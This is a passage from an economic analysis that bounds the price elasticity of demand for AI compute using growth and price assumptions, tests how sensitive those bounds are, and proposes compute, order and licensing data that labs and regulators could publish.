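Take Epoch AI's 5-fold yearly growth in compute and a price that falls by a factor of 1.43. Suppose the analyst argues that better models and eager investors would have raised demand at least 2.5-fold a year at a constant price. Suppose the upper limit is 4-fold, slightly above the recent growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. The elasticity is then between

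$$\frac{\ln(5/4)}{\ln 1.43}\approx 0.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\ln(5/2.5)}{\ln 1.43}\approx 1.9$$

The range depends on both assumptions, so the analyst should show how it changes:

| Assumed yearly growth in demand at a constant price | Yearly fall in price (factor) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold to 4-fold | 1.43 | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| 2.5-fold to 4-fold | 1.3 to 1.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| 3-fold to 4-fold | 1.43 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
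| 3.6-fold to 4.5-fold | 1.43 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

We can tell whether demand is elastic only in the last row, because the whole range of demand growth there is above 3.5-fold. An analyst would need strong evidence to rule out growth below 3.5-fold, and I don't think anyone has it.

The elasticity lies between 0.6 and 1.9 if the assumptions are right. This range is not a confidence interval, so it doesn't imply a 95% chance that the elasticity falls within it. Its advantage is that critics can see which assumption to dispute. For example, someone who thinks the elasticity is 3 has to explain why demand at a constant price would have grown only about 1.7-fold a year.

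Imperfect instruments can narrow the range of plausible elasticities when we know the direction of their bias. An estimate based on memory prices is too low if AI demand drives those prices up, and one based on chip releases is too high if Nvidia speeds up releases during booms. If the first estimate were 0.7 and the second 1.6, the true elasticity would probably lie between them, apart from sampling error.

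### What labs and governments could publish

The most useful dataset would be each lab's compute by quarter, split between final training runs, other research and serving customers. It would also include the price the lab actually paid, its utilization and the number formats it used.

Dates matter almost as much as amounts because labs order clusters long before they use them. Labs would need to report when they ordered each cluster, when it was due and what price they expected. Researchers could then identify unexpected delays by comparing planned and actual opening dates. Labs would also need to report cancelled orders, because a lab may respond to a price increase by not building a cluster it had planned.

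Governments already collect some of this data. Under the November rule, US-headquartered companies can receive advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries without a licence only if certain reporting requirements are met. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications for data centres case by case. After a year or two, it could publish the chip numbers, dates and decisions, grouped so that they don't expose any one company. Records of refusals and long waits would be especially valuable, because they show when something other than price limited a lab's compute.

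Labs could also disclose their purchasing plans. Before a lab commits billions of dollars, its staff presumably work out how much compute it should buy if chips cost more or less than expected. A regulator could collect those plans in confidence and publish the average response to, say, a 20% price increase. Labs might not follow their plans, and a lab that hopes to avoid a tax on compute might exaggerate how much it would cut back. But each plan would show how much compute a lab expects to buy at different prices on the same day, with the same models, rivals and investors.
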